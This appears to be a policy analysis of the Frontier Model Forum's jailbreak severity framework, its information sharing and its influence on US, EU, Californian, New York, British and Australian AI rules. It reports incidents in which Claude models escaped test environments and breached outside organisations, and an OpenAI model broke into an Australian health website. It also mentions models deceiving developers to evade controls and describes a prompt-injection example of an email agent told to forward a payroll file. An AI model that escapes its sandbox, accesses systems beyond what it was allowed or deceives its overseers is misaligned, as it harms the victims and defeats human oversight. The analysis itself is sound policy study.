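Assessors may also have different interests. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Drawing on that experience, he reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that the companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, decide alone when to update the safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would at least make the two sides argue about the same four scores, but the companies would still have the final say.

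The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It needs both tests because assessors who share a blind spot can agree and still be wrong. For now, the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0.

The framework measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. This resembles the marginal baseline that the Forum warned in 2025 can lead to risk creep. Anthropic's draft also measures gain this way and gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

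A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a poor way for a government to track whether attackers are becoming more dangerous overall.

### Where the framework came from

The Forum's and Anthropic's scales have almost the same four dimensions, and both put the most weight on capability gain. They differ in some details:

| | Forum, version 1.0 | Anthropic's draft |
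|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | 3 | 4 |
| Final levels | Low to critical | Five, from "None" to "Critical" |
| If capability gain is zero | Ordinary policies apply | Scoring stops at the lowest level |
| Adjustments | Capability gain limits the effect of the other scores | Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it |

Tom's Hardware called the two documents "strikingly similar" but had no confirmation that the Forum's was based on Anthropic's draft. The Forum's announcement includes a statement by Anthropic's head of public affairs, who thanked security experts "across member companies" for developing the framework. Some of Anthropic's ideas probably reached the Forum through that joint work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google may also have passed some on, since according to @IT they were working with Anthropic on a common scale as Glasswing partners.

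The evidence for a link to the White House talks is weaker. Anthropic acknowledged government feedback on its own draft, so officials had some influence on that document. No published source connects the talks to the Forum's framework, and the Forum's announcement mentions no government contribution. The reported benchmarks also overlap only partly with the framework. Both cover which capabilities a jailbreak exposes, but the framework also covers how easily an attacker could discover the jailbreak, which wasn't in Transformer's summary of the benchmarks.

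The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026. It has promised to review them with its members and incorporate "relevant input" into an updated version. This is a better process than the open-ended email invitations in several of its earlier reports, because outsiders have a deadline and can compare the two versions. The Forum has not promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any.

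Five of the six members, all but Meta, endorsed the framework in the announcement. Three of the five spokespeople sit on the Forum's board, and only Amazon's has a job title in computer security.

### Break-ins during safety tests

The sharing channel would have suited the 2026 incidents in which companies' own models entered outside systems. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model had got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed real systems. Anthropic's *Security* page lists the investigation among its news. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had misconfigured the tests, and the incidents went back to April.

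If one company discovers that its test environment leaks and tells the others, they can check theirs the same day. However, such an incident doesn't fit easily into the agreement's categories. "Threats" covers attacks on models, but in these incidents the models were the attackers. A badly configured test is also not quite a flaw in a model. The best fit is probably "capabilities of concern", which includes offensive hacking and autonomy.

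Neither the Forum nor Anthropic has published evidence that the channel played any part. Members may have used it privately, which would leave little public evidence because the system is confidential. But the Forum could confirm that a warning went out and still keep the methods involved confidential, and its news on information sharing includes no such statement.

Anthropic's later public response included measures for its customers, such as a new system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This may help catch an attacker who uses Claude, but it wouldn't alert another company that its test environment might be leaking.

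Nothing the Forum has published about the agreement requires a member to notify a government about a break-in, even when the victim is in that government's country. The US government has Anthropic's promise from July, but officials elsewhere, such as in Australia, would have to hear from the company, the victim or another government. Late notice to them would not breach any published term of the agreement.

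## How have the Forum's documents entered US federal policy?

Between September 2024 and March 2026 the Forum answered five requests for comment from the US government, and in June 2026 its director testified to Congress. These texts are public, so readers can compare the Forum's requests with what the government later published. NIST's guidelines on the misuse of AI models allow the best comparison, because NIST published one draft before the Forum's comment and another after it.

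### Four kinds of evidence

A government text can offer four kinds of evidence that the Forum influenced it:

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The text cites the Forum | Officials knew of the Forum's document | They may have added the citation after making up their minds |
| The text adopts the Forum's wording | Officials probably used the document, if the wording is unusual | Common phrases have many possible sources |
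| The text includes a change the Forum asked for | The request may have had an effect | Others may have asked for the same change |
| The text merely appears after the Forum's request | Very little | Officials may have planned it all along |

Unusual wording is the most convincing of these. If a bill in Congress covered models that outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, it would almost certainly have borrowed from the Forum's membership definition. The phrase "frontier models" alone would prove little, because everyone in the field uses it.

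A change that the Forum requested is better evidence of its influence if nobody else wanted the change and officials hadn't already started to make it. Both conditions matter a lot for the NIST guidelines.

### NIST's guidelines on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered NIST AI 800-1, is a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers. Its seven objectives range from anticipating misuse before developers train a model to disclosing how they manage the risk. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) commented on the draft on 9 September, and the institute released a second draft the following January (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025).

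Both of the institute's drafts use the term "dual-use foundation model" from the 2023 executive order on AI. It refers to a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts acquire a weapon. The Forum's definition of a frontier model depends on how a model compares with older ones. A 2024 model that met the order's definition would still meet it today, but it would almost certainly not be a frontier model.

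The Forum praised the first draft's attention to security and made four main requests:

| What the Forum wanted | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit commitment to *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to existing tools | Developers should compare the model with "alternative resources", but the term doesn't appear | The guidelines use the term and apply only to marginal risk |
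| An explanation of which experts are relevant, and whether this means scientists | Developers should consider consulting "external experts with relevant expertise" | The main text has no definition, but an endnote lists several fields |
| More warning that publishing details of tests can help attackers | Developers should share what they can "without introducing risks to public safety" | The same limit, plus the option of sharing sensitive details only with national security authorities |
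| A clear distinction between a model and a system built on it | The glossary has no separate entry for "system" | Still no entry, but developers should consider testing the model alone, with safeguards, and inside a product |

The Forum's clearest result was on marginal risk. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft, lists marginal risk as one of five key updates.

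However, the Forum wasn't alone in asking for it. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, told NIST more bluntly that it "should adopt a marginal risk approach". It pointed out that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had already done so in a July 2024 report on open models, which the Forum's comment also mentioned. NTIA and NIST both belong to the Commerce Department, so NIST had a good reason to do the same even without outside pressure. When the institute explained marginal risk in the second draft, it cited NTIA and an academic paper, not the Forum.

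The Forum may also have helped indirectly. In its comment to NIST, the AI Alliance quoted the Forum's July 2024 brief on safety evaluations to support its own request. The two requests weren't fully independent, since Meta co-founded the AI Alliance and is a member of the Forum.

The first draft already told developers to compare a new model with "other machine learning models and digital tools", so part of the change was only a new name for an existing idea. But the revised guidelines are limited entirely to marginal risk, so they don't cover a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. This encourages the "risk creep" the Forum later warned about.

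The Forum recommended experts with formal scientific training, such as virologists and others with PhDs and laboratory experience. The institute's endnote also lists expertise in law enforcement, national security and biodefense. The broader list seems more sensible, because a virologist can tell whether a set of instructions would work, but an investigator may know more about who would try to follow them.

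The Forum suggested publishing some of the test questions and withholding the rest. The first draft had already asked for only a "representative subset" of the data. The institute added a footnote about the trade-off between openness and security, roughly as the Forum wanted.

The institute also weakened the section on disclosure in a way the Forum hadn't requested. In the first draft, it recommended that companies report on their risk management to people who were independent of them and free to reveal failings publicly, but it dropped this recommendation from the second. It also changed the stated purpose of the reports from promoting accountability to advancing the science of AI safety.

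### A change the Forum didn't ask for

The change to risk thresholds may be the most important revision. In the first draft, developers were supposed to decide what level of misuse risk was unacceptable, set a threshold for each threat, and document it. In the second, they are supposed to match safeguards to the capabilities they expect a model to have. The guidelines still refer to a company's "risk tolerances", but companies are no longer expected to record the level of risk they would refuse to accept.

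This resembles the Forum's preference for capability thresholds over risk thresholds, but the similarity more likely comes from the companies' own policies, which already worked this way, than from the Forum's influence. The institute had cited the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies in its first draft. The Forum didn't publish its argument for capability thresholds until 7 February 2025, about three weeks after NIST released the second draft, and its September comment didn't raise the subject.

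### Who else claimed credit

NIST received feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. Of the five updates it listed, only the one on marginal risk matches one of the Forum's main requests. Three match requests from the AI Alliance, which had also asked NIST to account for open models and to give guidance to companies other than the original developer.

The AI Alliance later announced that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback", including more detail on timelines. SIIA, a software trade association, had wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST didn't do this in the second draft, but it added a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may be hard to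 achieve fully. Because so many commenters asked for overlapping changes, several groups can honestly see their own advice in the same text.

The second draft has 111 endnotes, and none of them cites the Forum, although it had published eight issue briefs by then. The notes do cite documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the first draft cited safety policies from all six of the Forum's current members. The institute was clearly willing to use industry sources, but it cited the companies' own documents rather than the Forum's.

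The Forum was probably one of several contributors to the new emphasis on marginal risk. The public evidence for any greater influence on AI 800-1 is weak.

### Biology and the AI Action Plan

In October 2024 the institute asked for advice on AI models made for chemistry and biology, such as programs that design proteins. *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (Meserole, 2024), the Forum's reply of 3 December, concentrated on the combination of general-purpose models with these specialized tools. A novice who can't operate a protein design program might get a chatbot to choose the settings, interpret the results and fix errors. The Forum wanted controlled studies of how much a chatbot helps people use such tools, and of how well it can operate them by itself.

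Six weeks later, NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 with a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The draft cites the October request but not the Forum's reply, and six weeks is a short time to read the replies and write a long appendix, so the timing is very weak evidence that the Forum influenced the draft. The Forum later addressed the topic itself in a July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools.

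In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum sent the White House a three-page response about the planned AI Action Plan (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The Forum recommended that NIST and the national laboratories improve the science of testing AI, that the US work with foreign testing bodies such as the UK's, and that government experts continue to evaluate models for national security risks.

The White House published the plan in July 2025. It supported the science of evaluation and gave CAISI a role in testing frontier models for national security risks together with their developers. This is close to what the Forum wanted, but the government had been doing such tests since 2024 and received more than 10,000 responses to its request for comments. The Forum had mostly asked it to "continue" existing work, so the government could have done much of what the Forum asked without changing anything.

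A missing citation is weaker evidence here than in AI 800-1 that the government did not use the Forum's work, because the Forum's response ends with a statement that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution". The White House had asked respondents to include that wording.

The Forum also adjusted the response to a new audience. In its two 2024 letters, both to the Biden administration, it described its mission as the "safe" development of frontier AI. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, it wrote "secure" instead, and wrote approvingly of what the first Trump administration had recognized about standards. It used "safe" again in September 2025 and "secure" in March 2026, so this wasn't a permanent change of policy.

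### Testing standards and AI agents

NIST's "zero drafts" are early versions of standards that it prepares with public input and then passes to official standards bodies. One covers the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. In comments on that draft's outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models.

It gave the example of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a tester knows what to check. A general-purpose model can respond to almost anything, so the tester first has to work out which dangers to look for.

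The Forum recommended its own four technical reports as material for the appendix, especially those on capability assessments and third-party assessments. It had presented the one on third-party assessments as a description, not a standard. The Forum also wanted NIST to send the result to the international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, so an account of what six American companies do could become part of an international standard.

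This submission's influence would be easier to trace than that of the others because the reports contain some unusual terms, such as "bottleneck assessment". Finding these terms in a NIST standard would be strong evidence that the Forum's work had an effect. The Forum also repeated its earlier requests about marginal risk, scientific expertise, and the difference between models and systems, which suggests that success with one NIST document doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

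In March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) replied to CAISI's questions about the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as email or a web browser. Its main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For instance, an agent sorting a manager's email might open a message containing invisible instructions to forward the payroll file. The Forum called this an unsolved problem and asked for tests in highly realistic conditions, guidance on which tools agents should have access to, and repeatable ways to measure agents' reliability.

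NIST announced an initiative on agent standards on 17 February, three weeks before this reply, so the reply can't have caused it. If anything, the government may have influenced the Forum, since CAISI asked its questions in January and the Forum published its own brief on agent security in June.

In its five submissions, the Forum mostly asks for research, guidance and clearer definitions, and it neither demands nor opposes any binding rule. Because officials can easily agree to such requests, it is hard to tell whether the Forum made any difference.

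### The House testimony

On 4 June 2026, Meserole told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then listed several priorities for policymakers:

- strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones
- explain what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law
- clarify when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies
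- address adversarial distillation, without which he thought any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective"
- invest in harder and more realistic tests of hacking ability

Some of this would help the Forum and its members directly. The Forum runs one of the existing channels, and competition law limits what its members can share through it. Clearer disclosure rules would protect the companies' secrets, though they might also encourage companies to tell the government more.

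Meserole also argued that the newest models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for its Mythos model.

If progress is steady and predictable, improving existing institutions looks more reasonable than hurrying to build new ones. But even a steady rise in scores can make models suddenly more dangerous. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in an attack may be useless to a novice who can't do the tenth, while the next model, only one step better, lets that novice carry out the attack.

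The testimony cites four of the Forum's publications, including the brief on agent security published the day before. The Forum itself presented this work to legislators, so the citations don't show that anyone in Congress used it.

Eight days after the hearing, the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Meserole had asked how export law applied to sharing information, but he hadn't recommended restricting any model.

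Meserole's testimony also mentions a possible route into federal practice without a new law. INCITS, a US information technology standards committee, has a project called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". He told the subcommittee that the Forum contributes to standards efforts, but didn't specify its role in this one. Since March 1996, US law has directed federal agencies to use standards from private standards bodies where practical. If INCITS adopted parts of the Forum's guidance, agencies could rely on them without citing the Forum.

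### Does the Forum lobby?

In his testimony, Meserole referred to the Forum's policy against lobbying. Whether the Forum follows it depends on what counts as lobbying.

The main federal lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires lobbyists to register and report their work. Its definition of a "lobbying contact" excludes testimony to a congressional committee, replies to official requests for public comment, written comments filed in a public proceeding, and publications that anyone can read. The House testimony and the five submissions are therefore almost certainly not lobbying under this law.

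The tax rules for business associations are stricter in one respect. Voluntary testimony can count as lobbying if the witness refers to specific legislation and takes a position on it. Meserole named no bill, so his testimony probably doesn't count as lobbying under these rules either.

The law also leaves out much private persuasion, so its definition of lobbying is a poor measure of influence. It covers conversations with members of Congress and their staff, but in the executive branch it mainly covers senior officials, political appointees and the president's own office. Someone could spend weeks urging a NIST scientist to rewrite a draft without making a lobbying contact. An organization can also make a few lobbying contacts without having to register, because the law exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying.

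Telling Congress to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels" is advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word. The Forum's claim is fair if it means that the Forum doesn't campaign for or against particular bills, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the Forum doesn't try to influence policy.

### How companies reach the government without the Forum

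The member companies have less need for the Forum to lobby because they do it themselves. All six employ registered lobbyists, who can raise subjects that would divide the Forum or fall outside its mission. Two members sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan on subjects that the Forum's response did not mention. OpenAI's proposals included relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports.

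Companies can also reach Congress first on subjects that the Forum does cover. OpenAI wrote to a House committee about distillation on 12 February 2026. The Forum published its brief on the subject 11 days later, and Meserole raised it with the subcommittee in June. By then, legislators had heard about the problem from a company with a commercial interest in solving it. The Forum's testimony may have made the concern look more like a shared technical judgment.

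CAISI's testing agreements give the government direct experience with particular models, which the Forum's documents can't provide. Under its earlier name, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. It published an evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Within weeks, the second draft of the AI 800-1 guidelines cited both evaluations in its endnotes.

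By May 2026, the Guardian had reported agreements between the Commerce Department and Google, Microsoft and xAI, in an article that Meserole cited to the subcommittee. xAI doesn't belong to the Forum, so the government can learn things from xAI that it can't learn from the Forum's members.

The Forum supported voluntary evaluations by government experts in its March 2025 response to the White House, and it doesn't treat these agreements as competition. But the agreements make the government less dependent on the Forum. An agency that has tested a model can compare its own results with the developer's threshold, while the Forum's reports only describe how developers usually set their thresholds.

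## Did other governments take up the Forum's terms, or did the Forum take up theirs?

Companies were the first to use most of the terms in the Forum's guidance, followed by governments and then the Forum. The main exception is the founders' original definition of a frontier model, which the British government probably borrowed and improved.

### A founding promise and a borrowed definition

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and best practices on frontier AI safety. Four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. Amazon and Meta, also among the seven, joined the next year. Given the short interval, the four founding companies had presumably been discussing the Forum before they made the commitments, but it gave them a way to fulfill that commitment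 to the White House.

The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". That October the British government, preparing for its AI summit at Bletchley Park, used the same phrase and defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, though the founders and the government could both have worked from an earlier text.

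The founders' definition excluded every model already on the market, and a government fixed this by adding "match or". The companies then accepted nearly the same wording at the Seoul summit in May 2024. This is good evidence that the definition was a boundary object, because a government had adapted it for its own use and the companies could still work with it.

The Forum has since replaced this definition, and the EU, California and New York all use training compute instead.

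### What the companies promised at Seoul

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including all six of the Forum's current members, but not the Forum itself. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, the companies promised to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
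- not develop or deploy a model "at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds
- explain how outsiders, if any, help to assess their models and their compliance
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025

This arrangement came from outside government. The report on risk taxonomy in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series credits earlier work by Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, and Google DeepMind published its own framework four days before the Seoul announcement. But the Seoul text put more emphasis on governments. Companies were supposed to set thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", align them with relevant international agreements, and share with trusted officials any details they couldn't publish.

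The promise had a visible effect. Ten of the 12 developers on the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 list of published frameworks were among the 16 original signatories. The other two were Magic and Nvidia, although the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organizations had signed by February 2025. The six original signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi.

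None of those six belongs to the Forum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before Seoul. Among the other companies, all three Forum members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) had published one, compared with four of the ten non-members. Membership may have helped, but those three also have far more staff and money than most of the non-members.

### How the Forum interpreted the promise

The Forum published its brief on the components of a framework in November 2024, three months before the deadline. The brief was more specific than the Seoul commitments in some places. It named CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as the risks to cover, whereas the commitments mentioned only severe risks in general. It also suggested scheduling assessments by how much a model's capabilities had improved, for example every time it became four times as capable on the relevant measures.

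Elsewhere the brief was weaker than the Seoul commitments. Companies had agreed there that home governments and other trusted actors should help define the thresholds. The Forum quoted this in a footnote, but the brief's main text asked firms only to "disclose how firms received input" from such actors, as appropriate. The brief also left out the requirements to give specific examples of intolerable situations and to monitor how close a model was to a threshold.

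The two texts differ most on what a company should do when safeguards fail. Companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy the model at all. The brief called for "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". Suppose a company finishes training a model that could help with a serious cyberattack but has no effective safeguards for it. If the company keeps the model off the market but lets its engineers use it to write code, it arguably satisfies the brief's wording. Whether it satisfies the Seoul text depends on whether internal use counts as deployment, which the commitments don't specify.

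The Forum acknowledged that other approaches might also meet the commitments, but the companies explaining what the commitments required were the same ones that had made them.

### Which came first?

The table gives early examples of four ideas. Their names varied, so the dates are for the ideas and not always the exact terms. The last column includes two documents not mentioned earlier. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* is a British government paper that described "responsible capability scaling" and thresholds tied to safeguards, and the other document is the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

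| Term | Early company use | First Forum definition | Early government text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | November 2024 | *Emerging Processes*, October 2023 |
| Capability threshold | The same policy, September 2023 | November 2024 | *Emerging Processes*, October 2023; Seoul, May 2024 |
| Third-party assessment | OpenAI's GPT-4, tested by the group that became METR, March 2023 | August 2025 | White House commitments, July 2023 |
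| Incident reporting | No clear starting date | May 2026 | G7 code of conduct, October 2023; EU AI Act, 2024 |

A government text came before the Forum's definition in every case, by about a year for frameworks and thresholds and by two and a half years for incident reporting, so officials can't have copied the Forum's definitions. Those definitions can still be useful because they are more detailed than the early government texts.

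The companies were also slow to adopt incident reporting. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (October 2025), which compared company frameworks with international risk standards, found reporting channels in only some of the frameworks. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found no information on a serious incident reporting framework at OpenAI.

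The Forum intends to adapt to official channels as they appear. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it planned to make its practices compatible with incident reporting "where appropriate". By then, California's reporting law had been in force for more than a month.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter resembles the Forum's guidance in outline. In both, the developer writes a framework, tests the model against capability levels, adds safeguards and decides whether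 the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Forum's brief on components can't explain the resemblance. The first draft of the Code, published on 14 November 2024, six days after the brief, already called for a "Safety and Security Framework". Both followed Seoul and the earlier company policies. The Forum's later work on thresholds could have influenced the final version, but so could dozens of other submissions.

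The table compares the Forum's guidance with the Code and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026.

| | Forum guidance | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A voluntary outline | Signatories write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Thresholds | The company chooses | The company chooses, but they must be measurable and include one the model hasn't reached | The company chooses and describes them |
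| Outside assessors | Useful in appropriate cases | Required, with exceptions | The company must disclose how it uses them |
| Incident reports | Define incidents precisely and allow time for analysis | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | None | None for leaving the Code, but fines for breaching the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

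The Code goes further than the Forum on outside assessors. It requires developers to use them unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The Forum's report on third-party assessments, published less than a month later, still left the decision to developers.

The Code also requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three roughly match the areas where the Forum found its members converging. Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to mislead voters on a large scale, was not among those areas.

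Under the Code, developers report incidents in stages. If a model seriously disrupts a power grid, the developer has two days to send a first notice and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This addresses most of the concern in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief that early deadlines produce unreliable analysis. The Code had been public for ten months when the brief came out, but the brief doesn't mention the Code or any specific law.

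### California and New York

SB 53 matches the Forum's vocabulary most closely, because it calls the document it requires from developers a "frontier AI framework". The July 2025 version of the bill called this document a "safety and security protocol". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed the name before the legislature passed the bill in September.

The new name could have come from the Forum, which had used "Frontier AI Frameworks" in the title of a report on 18 June, or from Meta, which had published a policy called the *Frontier AI Framework* that February. The dates are consistent with the Forum being the source, but the words are too ordinary to prove a connection.

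SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company could cite the Forum's reports as industry consensus, and the fact that the Forum's members include six of the largest developers would support that claim. However, the law doesn't name the Forum or make its guidance binding, and the company only has to describe its approach.

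Lawmakers were stricter than the Forum about making companies follow their published frameworks. A company that ignores its own framework risks a penalty in California, not just the embarrassment it would risk under the Forum's guidance. But the law doesn't set the thresholds, so a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

California's SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than the Frontier Model Forum does. In its June 2025 report, the Forum described catastrophic economic damage as tens of billions of dollars and cited the British government's national risk register, which classes more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. SB 53 covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers dangers from a company's internal use of its models, which the Forum's 2024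 wording on "public deployment" could leave out.

New York's RAISE Act started further from the Forum's approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law, and the final text dropped the ban. The act still gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

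### Did the Forum itself take part?

The public record shows little Forum involvement in any of these three processes. Every public comment in the Forum's September 2025 list went to the US federal government. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) doesn't mention the EU Code, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it describes a side event at the Paris summit in February 2025 where panelists discussed how to align frameworks with global standards. Forum staff may have spoken to officials privately, but nothing published shows that this changed any of the texts.

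The Forum's members were much more active than the Forum itself, and they disagreed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Five of the six members signed the EU Code, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. The Forum could hardly have taken a position on the Code that suited both Meta and the other five.

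More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report uses the older term "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" and states that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. The writers, not the governments, controlled the content. References to Forum publications in such a report therefore show that researchers found them useful as accounts of company practice, but not that any government accepted the Forum's advice.

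### Thresholds that governments didn't set

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop their own shared thresholds for frontier AI, including thresholds for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Two and a half years later, British legislators were still asking for harms and acceptable risks to be defined. The lack of such definitions was the first of ten gaps in the country's safeguards listed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants ministers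 to decide what risks society should accept, with technical evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute.

This division of labor is close to the distinction in the Forum's reports between measuring a capability and deciding how much risk is acceptable. But the committee wants companies to be legally required to report near misses, while the Forum considers voluntary channels generally better suited to them.

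### Australia's plan

Australia has gone further than the UK in committing to a law. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into part of an Australian health statistics website during training. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the information the model reached was not sensitive personal data.

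SB 53 might not have required a report of such an incident even in California. Most of its incident categories involve death, injury or other catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory standards for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the plan, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

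1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks
3. allow independent evaluation of their models
4. notify the government rapidly of incidents
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated rules as the technology changes

The Forum's guidance covers the first five subjects in some form, but Australia would make them obligations with "significant penalties". The phrase "safety and security frameworks" is also closer to the EU Code's term than to the Forum's. Piper Alderman points out that each duty reflects a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister on 12 October, so the plan has an obvious domestic source.

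The biggest change from the Forum's approach is who assesses the models. The government's AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, whereas the Forum's guidance lets the developer choose the assessor. The parliamentary committee went further in its final report, recommending evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

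One of the committee's ideas would address the Forum's worry that companies will share less if they fear punishment. Regulators couldn't penalize a company using information it was required to give them about possible unauthorized activity, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. Australia already has similar protections for cyber incidents, so lawmakers could have drawn on a domestic model rather than the Forum's brief.

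OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The government hasn't published a draft law or a starting date, and it still has to decide what counts as a frontier AI company, a serious risk and a reportable incident. Piper Alderman expects the government to consult on the details. If the Forum submits its definitions, readers can compare them with the law that follows, as they can with NIST's two drafts.

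## What do critics say about standards set by industry, and how do defenders answer?

Critics attacked the Forum on the day its founders announced it, three months before it published its first document. Because the Forum had no record yet, they could only object to industry standards in general. Its record since then supports some of their objections better than others.

Early press coverage also made the Forum sound more powerful than it is. Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) introduced it as the companies' "own regulatory body", and Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it a "self-regulatory AI industry club". A self-regulatory organization makes rules for its members and enforces them, often under government supervision. The Forum only publishes guidance, which members can ignore without penalty.

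The table sets out five objections, and what would show that each one applies to the Forum in particular.

| Objection | Reasoning | Evidence that would tie it to the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Companies pay for strict standards, so they will write lenient ones | Guidance weaker than what governments or independent experts had asked for |
| No binding force | A company can drop a promise when keeping it gets expensive | Members abandoning a practice that the Forum recommends |
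| Narrow scope | Work on weapons and hacking leaves out harms such as discrimination | Forum documents that omit these harms, and officials who then neglect them |
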